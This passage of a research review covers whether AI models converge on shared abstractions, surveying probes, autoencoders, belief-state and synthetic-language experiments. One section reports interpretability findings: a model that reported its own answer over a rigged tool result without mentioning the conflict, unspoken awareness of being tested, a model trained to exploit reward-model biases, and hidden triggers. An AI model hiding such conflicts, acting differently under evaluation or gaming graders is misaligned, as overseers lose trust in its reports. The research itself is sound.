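Captions omit most of what is in an image, so the language models may have lacked the information they needed to agree with the vision models. To check, the researchers had Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its level between vision models, but RSA was only 51–58%. When the researchers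 kept only the three main directions of variation in each representation, RSA rose from 0.55 to 0.75.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Gröger and colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion about large-scale structure. It argued that the earlier comparison had mixed two questions: whether the measure was local or global, and whether it took account of distances. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. The measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items into one tree for each model, then counts the links that two models share. This count also rose with the models' ability after calibration, and all 204 pairs scored above chance.

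Requiring the distances to match as well had a much larger effect. At one setting, a 10% difference in a link's length reduced its contribution from 1 to about 0.39. With that setting, 39% of the models' agreement on neighbours and 35% of their agreement on the tree remained, and the trend with ability weakened.

You et al. conclude that relations between items converge at both scales, while distances converge much less. However, their two measures of relations overlap, because the shortest tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. They also used the same 1,024 images and captions as the original study, so their result doesn't answer Koepke et al.'s objection about larger collections.

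These criticisms weaken the platonic hypothesis more than the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction leaves out detail, so two models could share the concept of a car and still disagree about which two cars are most alike. Agreement in three main directions of variation even looks like the compact summary that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But those directions might only separate groups as broad as animals and vehicles, which almost any account of learning would predict. People also sorted ImageNet's pictures into named categories, so those categories are one of the main ways in which the pictures differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that a representation depends on the test data as well as the model, so the model alone is unlikely to explain alignment.

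A better test would use items whose useful abstraction is not their obvious category. For example, an experimenter could give models records of flasks and check whether their internal representations of flasks under similar stress are close together, even when the flasks differ in size, pressure and make.

### Translation without paired texts

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, a researcher should be able to match the arrangements without knowing which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other, much as two unlabelled maps can be aligned by the shape of the coastline. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for models that turn a passage into a single vector.

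Researchers trained a network to translate vectors from one model to another through a shared intermediate space. It learned from a million passages for each model, and the two sets had no passages in common. Training rewarded the network for producing translations that a second network could not distinguish from real vectors, for recovering the original vector after translating it there and back, and for preserving the relations between vectors.

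They then tested the translations on new passages from the same source. For each translated vector, they found the closest real vector among 8,192 candidates, which belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. This is impressive, but some pairs needed no translation. The vectors of two models that both build on the older language model BERT already matched perfectly. Models with different foundations, such as GTR and Granite, are better evidence. Their unmodified vectors matched only about as often as chance would predict, but the translated vectors matched about 99% of the time in both directions.

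The translators remained accurate for most pairs on tweets but not on medical records, where only 1% of the translated records matched for one pair and 100% matched for another. Jha and colleagues trained each translator from several starting points and kept the best, because such training is unstable. The common structure is therefore real for ordinary English passages, but a single translator doesn't reliably capture it for specialised ones.

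Shared training is a confound here too, because all the models learned from human text. As Usama and Chang note, Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that overlap in training data and tasks causes some of the convergence between models.

Matching shapes also don't prove that models use their representations in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that part of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, and suggests studying what representations do in a task. Probes and interventions are two ways to do this.

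### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a specific property from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the pressure in a flask, a researcher would give the model many accident reports, record its activations, and train the probe on some of the reports to predict the pressure from those activations. If the probe succeeds on the remaining reports, the activations contain information about pressure.

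The model may not use that information, though. The researcher can test this by removing the directions in the activations that the probe used. If the model's answers about the flask change, those directions affected them. The researcher can also try steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push the model towards a concept.

Usama and Chang used both methods to test whether models share a representation of correctness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers, depending on the version of the test. They concluded that the models share information about correctness but don't use it.

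A simpler explanation is that the probe found very little. It beat the guess by about three percentage points, so the directions it used may not have been the important ones. The model may also hold the same information in more than one place. The intervention's lack of effect would be strong evidence only if the probe had been accurate.

The same study divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that models process a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently. The scores are uncalibrated, so their exact values mean little, but the drop fits the older finding that early layers are more interchangeable than later ones. Part of the drop may have a trivial cause, since later layers prepare the next word and the models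 divide words into different pieces.

Agreement between models was also not a consistent sign of understanding. CKA was higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If convergence came from modelling reality well, we would expect the opposite. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they proposed this after seeing the results and have not tested it.

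These results mean that the choice of layer matters in a summarisation experiment. Two models could have similar representations of the source text and still select different facts for the summary. The models would appear to agree if the experimenter compared only early layers, but comparing only late layers might lead the experimenter to mistake a difference in wording for a difference in concepts.

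### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that searches for concepts without being told what they are. It rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder E turns an activation vector a into a long list of feature strengths z = E(a), most of which are zero, and its decoder D turns the list back into an approximation of a. In a common version, training minimises

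‖a − D(z)‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, they might name a feature "damaged glass" if it responds to broken beakers, cracked windows and burst flasks.

The dictionary depends partly on chance, so these features may not be the model's real concepts, and checking whether different models share them may not be a good test for natural abstractions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model and varied only the random starting values. In one case, they trained two versions of a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and only 30%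 of the features appeared in both. They found the same problem in three language models and with several autoencoder designs, though an older design was more consistent than a newer one.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly claims that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

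This makes a low match between two models hard to interpret. If 25% of the features in one model's dictionary appear in another's, but two dictionaries for the same model share only 30%, the models agree almost as much as the method allows, and the low match is weak evidence against shared abstractions. Researchers should therefore train several autoencoders on each model and compare agreement between models with agreement between dictionaries for the same model. They could also compare only the features that appear in all of a model's dictionaries, although these might recur only because the corresponding words are common.

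*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes another limitation, which is that an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate two features that are always active at the same time. For example, the pressure in a sealed, rigid flask rises with its temperature. If every text about flasks mentioned both, the autoencoder might learn one feature for the two. Another model's autoencoder could learn two features from more varied texts, and the models would seem to have different concepts even though only the texts differed.

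### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. The method is close to summarisation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a single activation vector and writes an explanation of it. The second sees only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the vector. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and they score it as

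1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of guessing the mean vector)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A summary as empty as "something happened" can remain stable in a summarisation chain, but an explanation that empty would score poorly here because it would be of little use for reconstructing a particular vector. However, an explanation can score well without being true or helping anyone predict events in the world, as long as the second copy can use it to reconstruct the vector.

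That raises the possibility of a private code, like the invented word that both Gemma and Gemini treated as a request for brevity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. Cutting the explanations to two or three sentences reduced the score substantially. This suggests that tight length limits could be a problem for summarisation experiments, since a few sentences could not convey all that the longer explanations did about one vector, and a model produces many vectors as it reads a document. But some of the lost information may have concerned grammar or the next word, which a summary does not need to include.

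The explanations are often wrong about details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than those about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved.

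Some of the explanations' content may also come from other summaries. Without preparation, the first copy wrote nonsense, so the researchers began by training both copies on texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a given passage. This preparation alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of Claude's texts persisted through the later training.

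This would be a serious confound in a test of convergence. Suppose an experimenter trained such a system for each of five models, and all five systems explained the activations for the flask report in terms of pressure. If the systems had all learned to write explanations from the same Claude-written examples, the agreement could come from Claude. The experimenter could prepare each system with examples from a different source, perhaps including people, and check whether the explanations still agreed.

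Interventions provide better evidence that an explanation describes something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". According to the explanation, the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked in about half of attempts, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. So the explanation captured part of the plan, but not precisely enough to control it reliably.

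### What models don't say

A model's output can be a poor guide to how the model produced it. In another Anthropic experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

Explanations of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that number instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to an output. The graph confirmed that the model had calculated its answer early and that this answer influenced the output more than the tool's did. Somebody who read only the reply would probably have assumed that 491 came from the code.

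A summary could mislead in the same way. Suppose the report and its summary both state that a flask held three atmospheres when it burst. The model that wrote the summary may have copied the number from the report, or it may have calculated the pressure from the temperature. Those are different ways of understanding the accident, and they would lead to different predictions about another flask with a faulty gauge.

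Models also represent things that they leave out of their output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They took 50 random positions from each transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation for any position referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested in its output. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

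The researchers can't check directly what the model believed, but, as expected, their measure rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. If a model's text doesn't mention an idea, that is therefore weak evidence that the idea is absent from its activations. Even if no summary mentions the faulty pressure gauge, every model may have represented the fault and left it out, either because it treated the fault as unimportant or because it followed the usual form of an accident report.

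Different methods can also give different impressions of how abstract a model's concepts are. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. When other AI agents investigated this model, the features of a sparse autoencoder revealed individual biases but not the general idea behind them. Natural language explanations mentioned the general idea at only one of the layers tested, and those from a later layer named only specific biases. A researcher who used only the sparse autoencoder, or only the later layer, might have concluded that the model lacked the abstraction.

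A model may be unable to put some information into words. The researchers mention hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, which other methods can sometimes detect even if the model can't describe them. They don't know how much this limits their explanations in general. If some natural abstractions also can't be put into words, summaries and natural language autoencoders would miss them, but a probe might find them.

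### Checking a summary against the activations

An experimenter could combine these methods to measure correspondence, the match between a summary's content and what the model computes with. The earlier example of 40 spherical flasks is suitable because the experimenter can calculate the best predictor of bursting, the stress in the glass (pr/2t).

The first requirement is a set of records in which pressure and stress are not strongly correlated. A flask with an excess pressure of 2 atmospheres, a radius of 50 mm and a wall 2 mm thick is under a stress of 25 atmospheres. Another with twice the pressure, a radius of 20 mm and a wall 4 mm thick is under a stress of 10 atmospheres. If the records included many such pairs, a model that relied on pressure would often make different predictions from one that relied on stress.

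Training a probe to predict stress seems the obvious next step, but it could give the wrong answer. The logarithm of the stress is a simple sum:

log(pr/2t) = log p + log r − log t − log 2

A linear probe can calculate this sum from separate representations of pressure, radius and thickness, even if the model never combines them. Swapping activations between flasks is a better test and could work as follows.

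1. The model reads the record of a new flask and predicts whether it will burst.
2. The experimenter reruns the model, but replaces its activations at one layer with those from a flask that has different dimensions and the same stress. If the model relies on stress, its prediction should barely change.
3. The experimenter repeats the swap with a flask that has the same pressure and a very different stress. Now the prediction should change. Without this step, a lack of change might only mean that the chosen activations had no influence.
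4. The model summarises all the records, and the experimenter checks whether the summary attributes the bursting to pressure, to stress or to something else.

If the model predicts from stress but writes about pressure, the summary understates what it has learned, perhaps because "high pressure" is the more familiar phrase. If it writes about stress but predicts from pressure, it can state the abstraction without using it, the same failure Mancoridis and colleagues found with definitions. The summary is a reasonable guide to the model's abstractions only if the model writes about the same quantity it predicts from, and then only for this kind of source.

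The experimenter has to make these checks while the model is reading the original records. Later in a summarisation chain, the model's activations can't contain anything about the source that the earlier summaries lost. By the 20th step, a summary about pressure might match the activations perfectly just because the model has read a text about pressure. Repeated summarisation therefore makes it harder to learn which abstractions the model found in the source.

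This design also tests every model against the same physical quantity instead of comparing one model's vectors with another's, so width, depth and the similarity of random networks can't inflate the result. If several models respond to stress in the same way, they have something specific and useful in common. But the experimenter has to know the quantity in advance. Natural language explanations could suggest candidates to test with swaps of this kind.

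Anyone can run a summarisation chain with a commercial model, but recording and changing activations requires the model's weights, so outside researchers can usually do this only with open models. They could check whether summaries match activations in those models, then decide how far to trust summaries written by closed ones. That inference would be weak if the closed models were much more capable or had learned to summarise differently.

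Even a successful result would not show why the models agree. Five models might all rely on pr/2t because their training data included the same textbooks. To find out whether models would learn such a quantity without human help, researchers need to train them in a world that no textbook describes.

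## Tests in artificial worlds with known structure

Experimenters who build a world know its correct abstraction before they test any model. They could simulate flasks that burst according to an invented law, under which the load on the glass is pr²/t instead of the real pr/2t, where p is the excess pressure, r the radius and t the wall thickness. Suppose two flasks have walls 1 mm thick, one with a radius of 20 mm and an excess pressure of 4 atmospheres, the other with a radius of 50 mm and an excess pressure of 1.5 atmospheres. By the real formula, the small flask is under slightly more stress (40 atmospheres against 37.5), but under the invented law the large one bears more than twice the load (3,750 against 1,600). A model that predicts the small flask will burst first is probably relying on textbooks, while one that predicts the large flask will burst first has learned something from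 the records.

Researchers have run several experiments with known hidden structure, mostly using strings of symbols instead of physical objects. The results are mainly evidence about convergence, and much less about whether the real world has compact abstractions.

### Simulating abstractability

In April 2021, Wentworth announced *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a project with one kind of experiment planned for each sub-claim. For abstractability, he would simulate a realistic system in detail and calculate how many numbers carry the information that matters far away. For human-compatibility, he would check whether those numbers correspond to anything people recognise. For convergence, he would train models in a world with known abstractions, as mentioned earlier.

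All three need a way to compute the information relevant at a distance, which is very hard in general. The obvious method averages over every possible combination of values of the variables in between. The answer can also be too large to write down. For a piece of wood made of 100 patches with two possible states each, a full table of their joint probabilities has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

Wentworth started with a case where the calculation is easy. *Computing Natural Abstractions* describes a network of 50,000 variables on a flat mesh, in which each variable is a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus normally distributed noise. The covariances between two regions therefore capture all the information one contains about the other. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the number of values needed to summarise that information completely.

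For two distant regions of 109 and 129 variables, the summary needed at most seven numbers, and probably about three after allowing for numerical error. Wentworth then compared the first region with a third one elsewhere in the network. The summary was again small, and its two most important components were almost identical to those from the first comparison, with correlations of about 0.996. The same few numbers therefore mattered in both comparisons, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

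The variables on a region's boundary always form a complete summary, because any influence has to pass through them. But when Wentworth enlarged a region, the number of boundary variables grew while the summary he found stayed the same size. Some weights give small summaries for uninteresting reasons. With weak connections, noise wipes out everything over a distance, and with strong ones, a single component dominates the whole network. Wentworth chose weights on the border between the two to avoid both cases.

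The layout of the network mattered more. In a random network where any two variables are only a few steps apart, summaries grew to about 10 or 12 numbers, and different vantage points agreed less reliably. Physical space is more like the mesh, since most things are far apart and interact through their neighbours. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that local interactions produce compact summaries, at least in linear systems. It can't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network and the simulation didn't include a model that learned.

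Wentworth hoped to extend the method to more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear over small regions. His September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that chaos made this unworkable. In a chaotic system, a trajectory can leave a small region, travel a long way and return close to where it started. What happens along the way determines which information survives, and an approximation that covers only the small region can't capture it. One reader tried a related calculation on hundreds of simulated particles and found that the numbers grew extremely large even though the overall arrangement looked stable, but they had not ruled out a programming error.

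The project instead produced two theorems: the telephone theorem and a generalisation of an older result in statistics. The older result is roughly that if many variables are independent given a small summary, their probabilities must follow one of a restricted family of formulas, which includes the normal and Poisson distributions. Knowing the form in advance makes abstractions much easier to store and search for. But after six months, Wentworth still had no program that could take a simulation and output its abstractions, although he thought he was close. The update includes no experiments with trained models.

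### Belief states

Other researchers have since run experiments that resemble Wentworth's proposed test of convergence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on symbols from a hidden Markov model. This is a process with a few hidden states. At each step it produces a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities for each combination. (The transformer is the architecture behind most language models, and its residual stream is the set of activations that passes from layer to layer.)

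An observer sees only the symbols. The best summary of everything seen so far is the belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the symbol x appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

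In one of the simplest examples, a sequence cycles through a 0, a 1, and then a random choice of 0 or 1. The observer doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began.

| Symbols seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

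In all three cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 0 and 1, the symbol after next is certain to be 0, and after 1 and 0 it is more likely to be 1. A summary that recorded only the odds for the next symbol would lose this difference. Training a network only to predict the next symbol still favours preserving the difference, because it will affect later predictions.

The belief state isn't always a natural latent. It mediates between past and future, since once it is known, nothing else about the past helps with prediction. Redundancy is a stricter condition, because the future must also reveal the belief state. The repeating cycle meets this condition approximately, since any long stretch of symbols reveals the position in the cycle. In a process whose hidden state changes randomly, later symbols may reveal little about what an observer should have believed earlier.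 Experiments on belief states therefore test whether networks learn sufficient summaries, which is only part of what the natural abstraction hypothesis claims.

The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. After training, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the mapped activations. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the pattern collapsed to a point.

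In Mess3, however, the belief state and the odds for the next symbol contain the same information, so separating them required a second process. This process produces two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Distances between the correct beliefs closely matched distances in the network's representation of them (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between next-symbol predictions matched poorly (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the researchers had fitted the representation to them, but the gap is large. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers, so comparing two models one layer at a time could miss an abstraction that both had learned.

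*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) also reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence by continually updating a single memory. This is evidence that two quite different architectures converge. But both kinds of network learned from the same symbols with the same objective, so architecture is the only one of the shared conditions emphasised by the convergent abstraction hypothesis that the result removes.

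*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a transformer trained on two processes that influence each other. After 50,000 training steps, linear probes recovered the correct belief about each process almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). A network that stored only the joint probabilities of both processes would give the same result, because a probe could add them up to get the probabilities for either one. The probes' accuracy alone therefore can't establish that the network represented the two processes as separate objects.

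### Correct predictions from different internals

Training seems to lead networks to represent belief states linearly, but the task doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts the process with the two random bits without representing the belief states linearly. A behavioural test could not distinguish this transformer from a trained network that predicts equally well, though a probe would.

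Planetary orbits are a more familiar example of the same problem. Someone can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and predict where it will be next year, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical. A network could likewise predict simulated orbits accurately without representing gravitational force. To find out whether it represents that force, an experimenter would have to change the simulation, for instance by doubling the star's mass or sending a second planet close to the first. The fitted ellipse would then give wrong predictions, while a model that used Newton's law could adjust to the change.

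Two models that both write "planets follow ellipses around their star" could also differ in this way. In an artificial world, it is easy to ask them about altered conditions and score their answers.

### How training affects abstraction

Models may also differ because of how they learned. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how this happens in a simplified network. The objects in their artificial world are either squares or circles, and either red or blue. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for shape among red objects. The same subtraction for blue objects gives a second direction. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two. A score of 1 means that the network represents shape along the same direction for both colours, so a probe trained to distinguish shapes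 on red objects should also work on blue ones.

This meaning of "abstraction" is narrower than Wentworth's because it concerns how consistently a network represents a property, not whether the property is useful far away. But a consistent direction makes a shared concept much easier to detect.

The score depends on how cleanly the data separate shape from colour. Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour, divided by the strength of shape alone. It is 0 if colour makes no difference to how shape appears. Write νₓ for its value in the inputs and νᵧ for its value in the targets the network learns to produce. For a linear network with L hidden layers, the theory's result for the end of training is equivalent to

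α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × νᵧ^(L/(L+1))

If νₓ = 1 and νᵧ = 0.25, a network with one hidden layer has ν = 0.5 and a final score of about 0.33. With eight hidden layers, the score is about 0.55, and more layers would bring it close to 0.6. Depth raises the score here because a deeper network depends more on the targets, which are cleaner than the inputs. If the targets were less clean than the inputs, depth would lower the score.

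The size of the initial weights doesn't affect the final score, but it affects how high the score rises along the way. Networks that start with very small weights come close to a perfect score and can stay there for a long time before declining. Since real training always stops at some point, two networks trained on the same data could have very different scores when it stops, even if further training would bring them to the same score.

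Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small image networks, using computer-generated pictures of objects. Each combination of shape and colour had 1,000 examples, with size, orientation and background colours varied randomly. Across 20 random starts, networks with larger initial weights reached lower maximum scores, deeper networks ended with higher scores, and later layers scored higher than earlier ones. The networks did not meet many of the theory's assumptions, so the results matched the predicted direction of each effect but not its exact size.

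These results fit the convergent abstraction hypothesis well, because the same world leads to different degrees of abstraction under different training conditions. They don't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, since all the networks learned to separate shape from colour to some extent. They also mean that a low match between two models could reflect depth or the stage of training, even if both had found the same property. The dependence on targets is harder to reconcile with the stronger hypothesis. If a task rewards treating red squares and blue circles as one group, training favours that grouping, however natural shape and colour seem to people.

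### Summaries of synthetic languages

None of these experiments used summaries, but the translation experiment mentioned earlier did. It is the closest existing model for a summarisation test in an artificial world. Its purpose was to find out whether summaries could help people oversee large volumes of research by AI systems.

The 48 languages were split equally among the six possible orders of subject, verb and object, and their rules came from the World Atlas of Language Structures. Each language had a basic grammar that applied to most phrases, and some rarer exceptions. One language, for example, put the object first, then the subject, then the verb. The ending "-sino" marked plurals, and the prefix "donu-" marked objects that were animals. The word for "not" was "fa" after a verb that ended in a vowel and "dani" after one that ended in a consonant.

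For each language, the strong model summarised the grammar after seeing 100 translated phrases, and the weaker model (the student) used the summary to translate 40 new ones. The summary's length limit was set in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. Every model had a glossary, so the summary needed to convey only the grammar. The experimenters counted a translation as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly, and they averaged the scores from eight attempts at each phrase.

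The summarisers were three versions of Claude, and the main student was Gemma 3 12B. Gemma translated 43% of phrases correctly with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in at most 150 tokens, and 40% with all 100 examples and no summary, a difference within the margin of error. With both the summary and the examples, it translated 50% correctly. Summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped only about as much as 15 examples, and those by Claude Haiku 4.5 helped as much as fewer than 10.

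In one control, Gemma did no better with a summary of the wrong language than with the glossary alone, so the benefit didn't come from general advice about translating. In another, Gemma wrote the summary itself, and that didn't help either.

A model could use an abstraction well and still explain it poorly. When the strong models translated phrases by working directly from the examples, Sonnet scored 93% and Opus 99%, yet Sonnet's summaries were far less useful to Gemma than Opus's. In the language described above, Sonnet put the verb in the wrong place and misread both "donu-" and the rule for negation. Two models' summaries of a natural text could likewise differ because one model is worse at summarising, even if both can use the same abstraction.

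A summary's value also depends on its reader. Opus's 150-token summary helped Gemma more than the complete rulebook used to generate the language. A rulebook cut down to the rules Opus had mentioned helped less than the summary, so the advantage came from Opus's wording rather than from omitting rules. Longer summaries eventually made Gemma's translations worse, even though they contained no fewer rules. A weaker reader, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with any summary, but when it only had to judge whether a translation was correct, Opus's summary raised its accuracy from 51% to 64%. If a reader performs badly, the experimenter should therefore try an easier task or a stronger reader before concluding that the summary lacks the information.

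A stability test would have missed most of this. Haiku wrongly wrote that the language above used subject-verb-object order, as English does. Another model could repeat this familiar error unchanged for 20 rounds, and several models might agree on it. Scoring the summary by its usefulness exposes the error as soon as a student tries to translate.

### A version with repeated summarising

An experimenter could turn this into a test of iterative summarisation with few changes.

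1. A strong model reads the 100 examples and writes a summary of at most 300 tokens.
2. A fresh copy of the model sees only that summary and shortens it to 200 tokens. Further copies reduce it to 150, 100 and 50, with several rounds at each length.
3. After each round, a student translates the same 40 new phrases, and the experimenter records its accuracy and which rules the summary states correctly.
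4. For comparison, the strong model also writes summaries of each length directly from the examples.

The last step separates the effect of repetition from the effect of length by comparing a 50-token summary from the end of the chain with one written directly. If the summary from the chain is less useful, the extra rounds have introduced errors or removed the wrong rules. Models may be able to avoid removing the wrong rules, since in the original experiment Opus was better than Sonnet and Haiku at keeping the rules that applied to the most phrases when some had to be dropped to save space.

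The equal split between word orders would also help to detect the summariser's prior. Putting the object first and the verb last is very rare in real languages, while the English order is common. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of mistakenly replacing the rare order with the English one, and later rounds never correct it. After 20 rounds, only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the chains that started with the rare order would still have it. Chains that started with the English order would show no such loss. Comparing the two groups would therefore measure how far the chains drift towards the summariser's prior, which is very difficult to do with natural text.

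The same languages would also suit the earlier test of summarising parts of a source separately, with 50 examples in each part. The basic grammar should be approximately a natural latent between the two halves, because either half reveals it and, with the glossary, it accounts for what they share. Rare exceptions are less likely to qualify because they may appear in only one half. If an exception appears in three of the 100 examples, a random split has about a 24% chance of putting all three in the same half. A model that saw only the other half could not discover the exception, so its absence from that model's summary would not count against convergence.

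The original languages have a weakness, which is that their rules come from real languages. The experimenters chose them because they thought models would have strong expectations about grammar. A test of the natural abstraction hypothesis should include some languages with rules that no human language uses, such as reversing the word order whenever a phrase contains exactly two animals. Otherwise, the models could succeed partly because they already knew what grammars look like.

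### The objection from artificiality

These worlds contain the abstraction because their designers put it there. A synthetic language has a grammar, and a hidden Markov model has hidden states. Finding that a model learns them doesn't show that forests, economies or human values have similarly compact descriptions. Experiments on belief states and synthetic languages therefore can't test abstractability, but they can test whether learners find a compact summary when one exists. A failure would matter, because a learner that missed the abstraction in a simple world would be unlikely to find it reliably in a complicated one.

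Shai and colleagues point out that any process that produces symbol sequences, including natural language, is equivalent to some hidden Markov model if the number of hidden states can be infinite. That makes the framework general, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because a model with infinitely many states may have no compact summary, and the hypothesis requires one. They also note that the belief states for realistic data would have more dimensions than a network can represent, so the network would have to discard something. Experiments on their small processes, with three to five states and at most three symbols, can't show what it would keep.

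This criticism applies less to Wentworth's mesh, since he specified only local interactions and the small summaries emerged from them. Its weakness is that everything in it is linear and normally distributed. *Introduction*, a later post on natural latents in such systems, calls this "the easy toy case" and says the universe is not even approximately like it. The post predicts that as two observers get farther apart, the concepts they share lose components one at a time instead of gradually blurring. This would support the assumption that abstractions are discrete, but only if it also holds in more complex systems.

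The other half of the objection is that small networks in small worlds may behave differently from language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model was given 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, with no further training and no explanation. The study used 40 such processes, 30 of them designed for the study and therefore unlikely to appear in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with R² values from 0.83 to 0.99.

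The models also seemed to use these representations. When the researchers changed the activations at the last ten letters to encode the belief that a different sequence would produce, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't bring them closer to the same target. However, a belief state also contains the odds for the next letter, and changing those odds alone might have produced some of the effect. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how common such representations are. Activations from simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before, also scored surprisingly high, though activations from the real sequences scored higher for most processes.

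The same study found another case in which a model computes more than its output shows. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted the next letter about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. But in most cases, a simple readout trained on a model's activations predicted it better than the model did.

Strings of letters are still very unlike ordinary writing, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known variable in English. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, which came from unrelated features of a sparse autoencoder. The hidden variable was the direction in use. At each token it had a 95% chance of staying the same, and otherwise it moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of the eight directions. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer from scratch on 400,000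 of these documents.

The new model tracked the variable, though far less accurately than in the toy experiments. A probe for the correct beliefs had an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made would get 76.2% right, and guessing would get 12.5%. Most of this ability didn't depend on the ring. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. It could recognise each direction from its effect on the text without having learned which was likely to come next.

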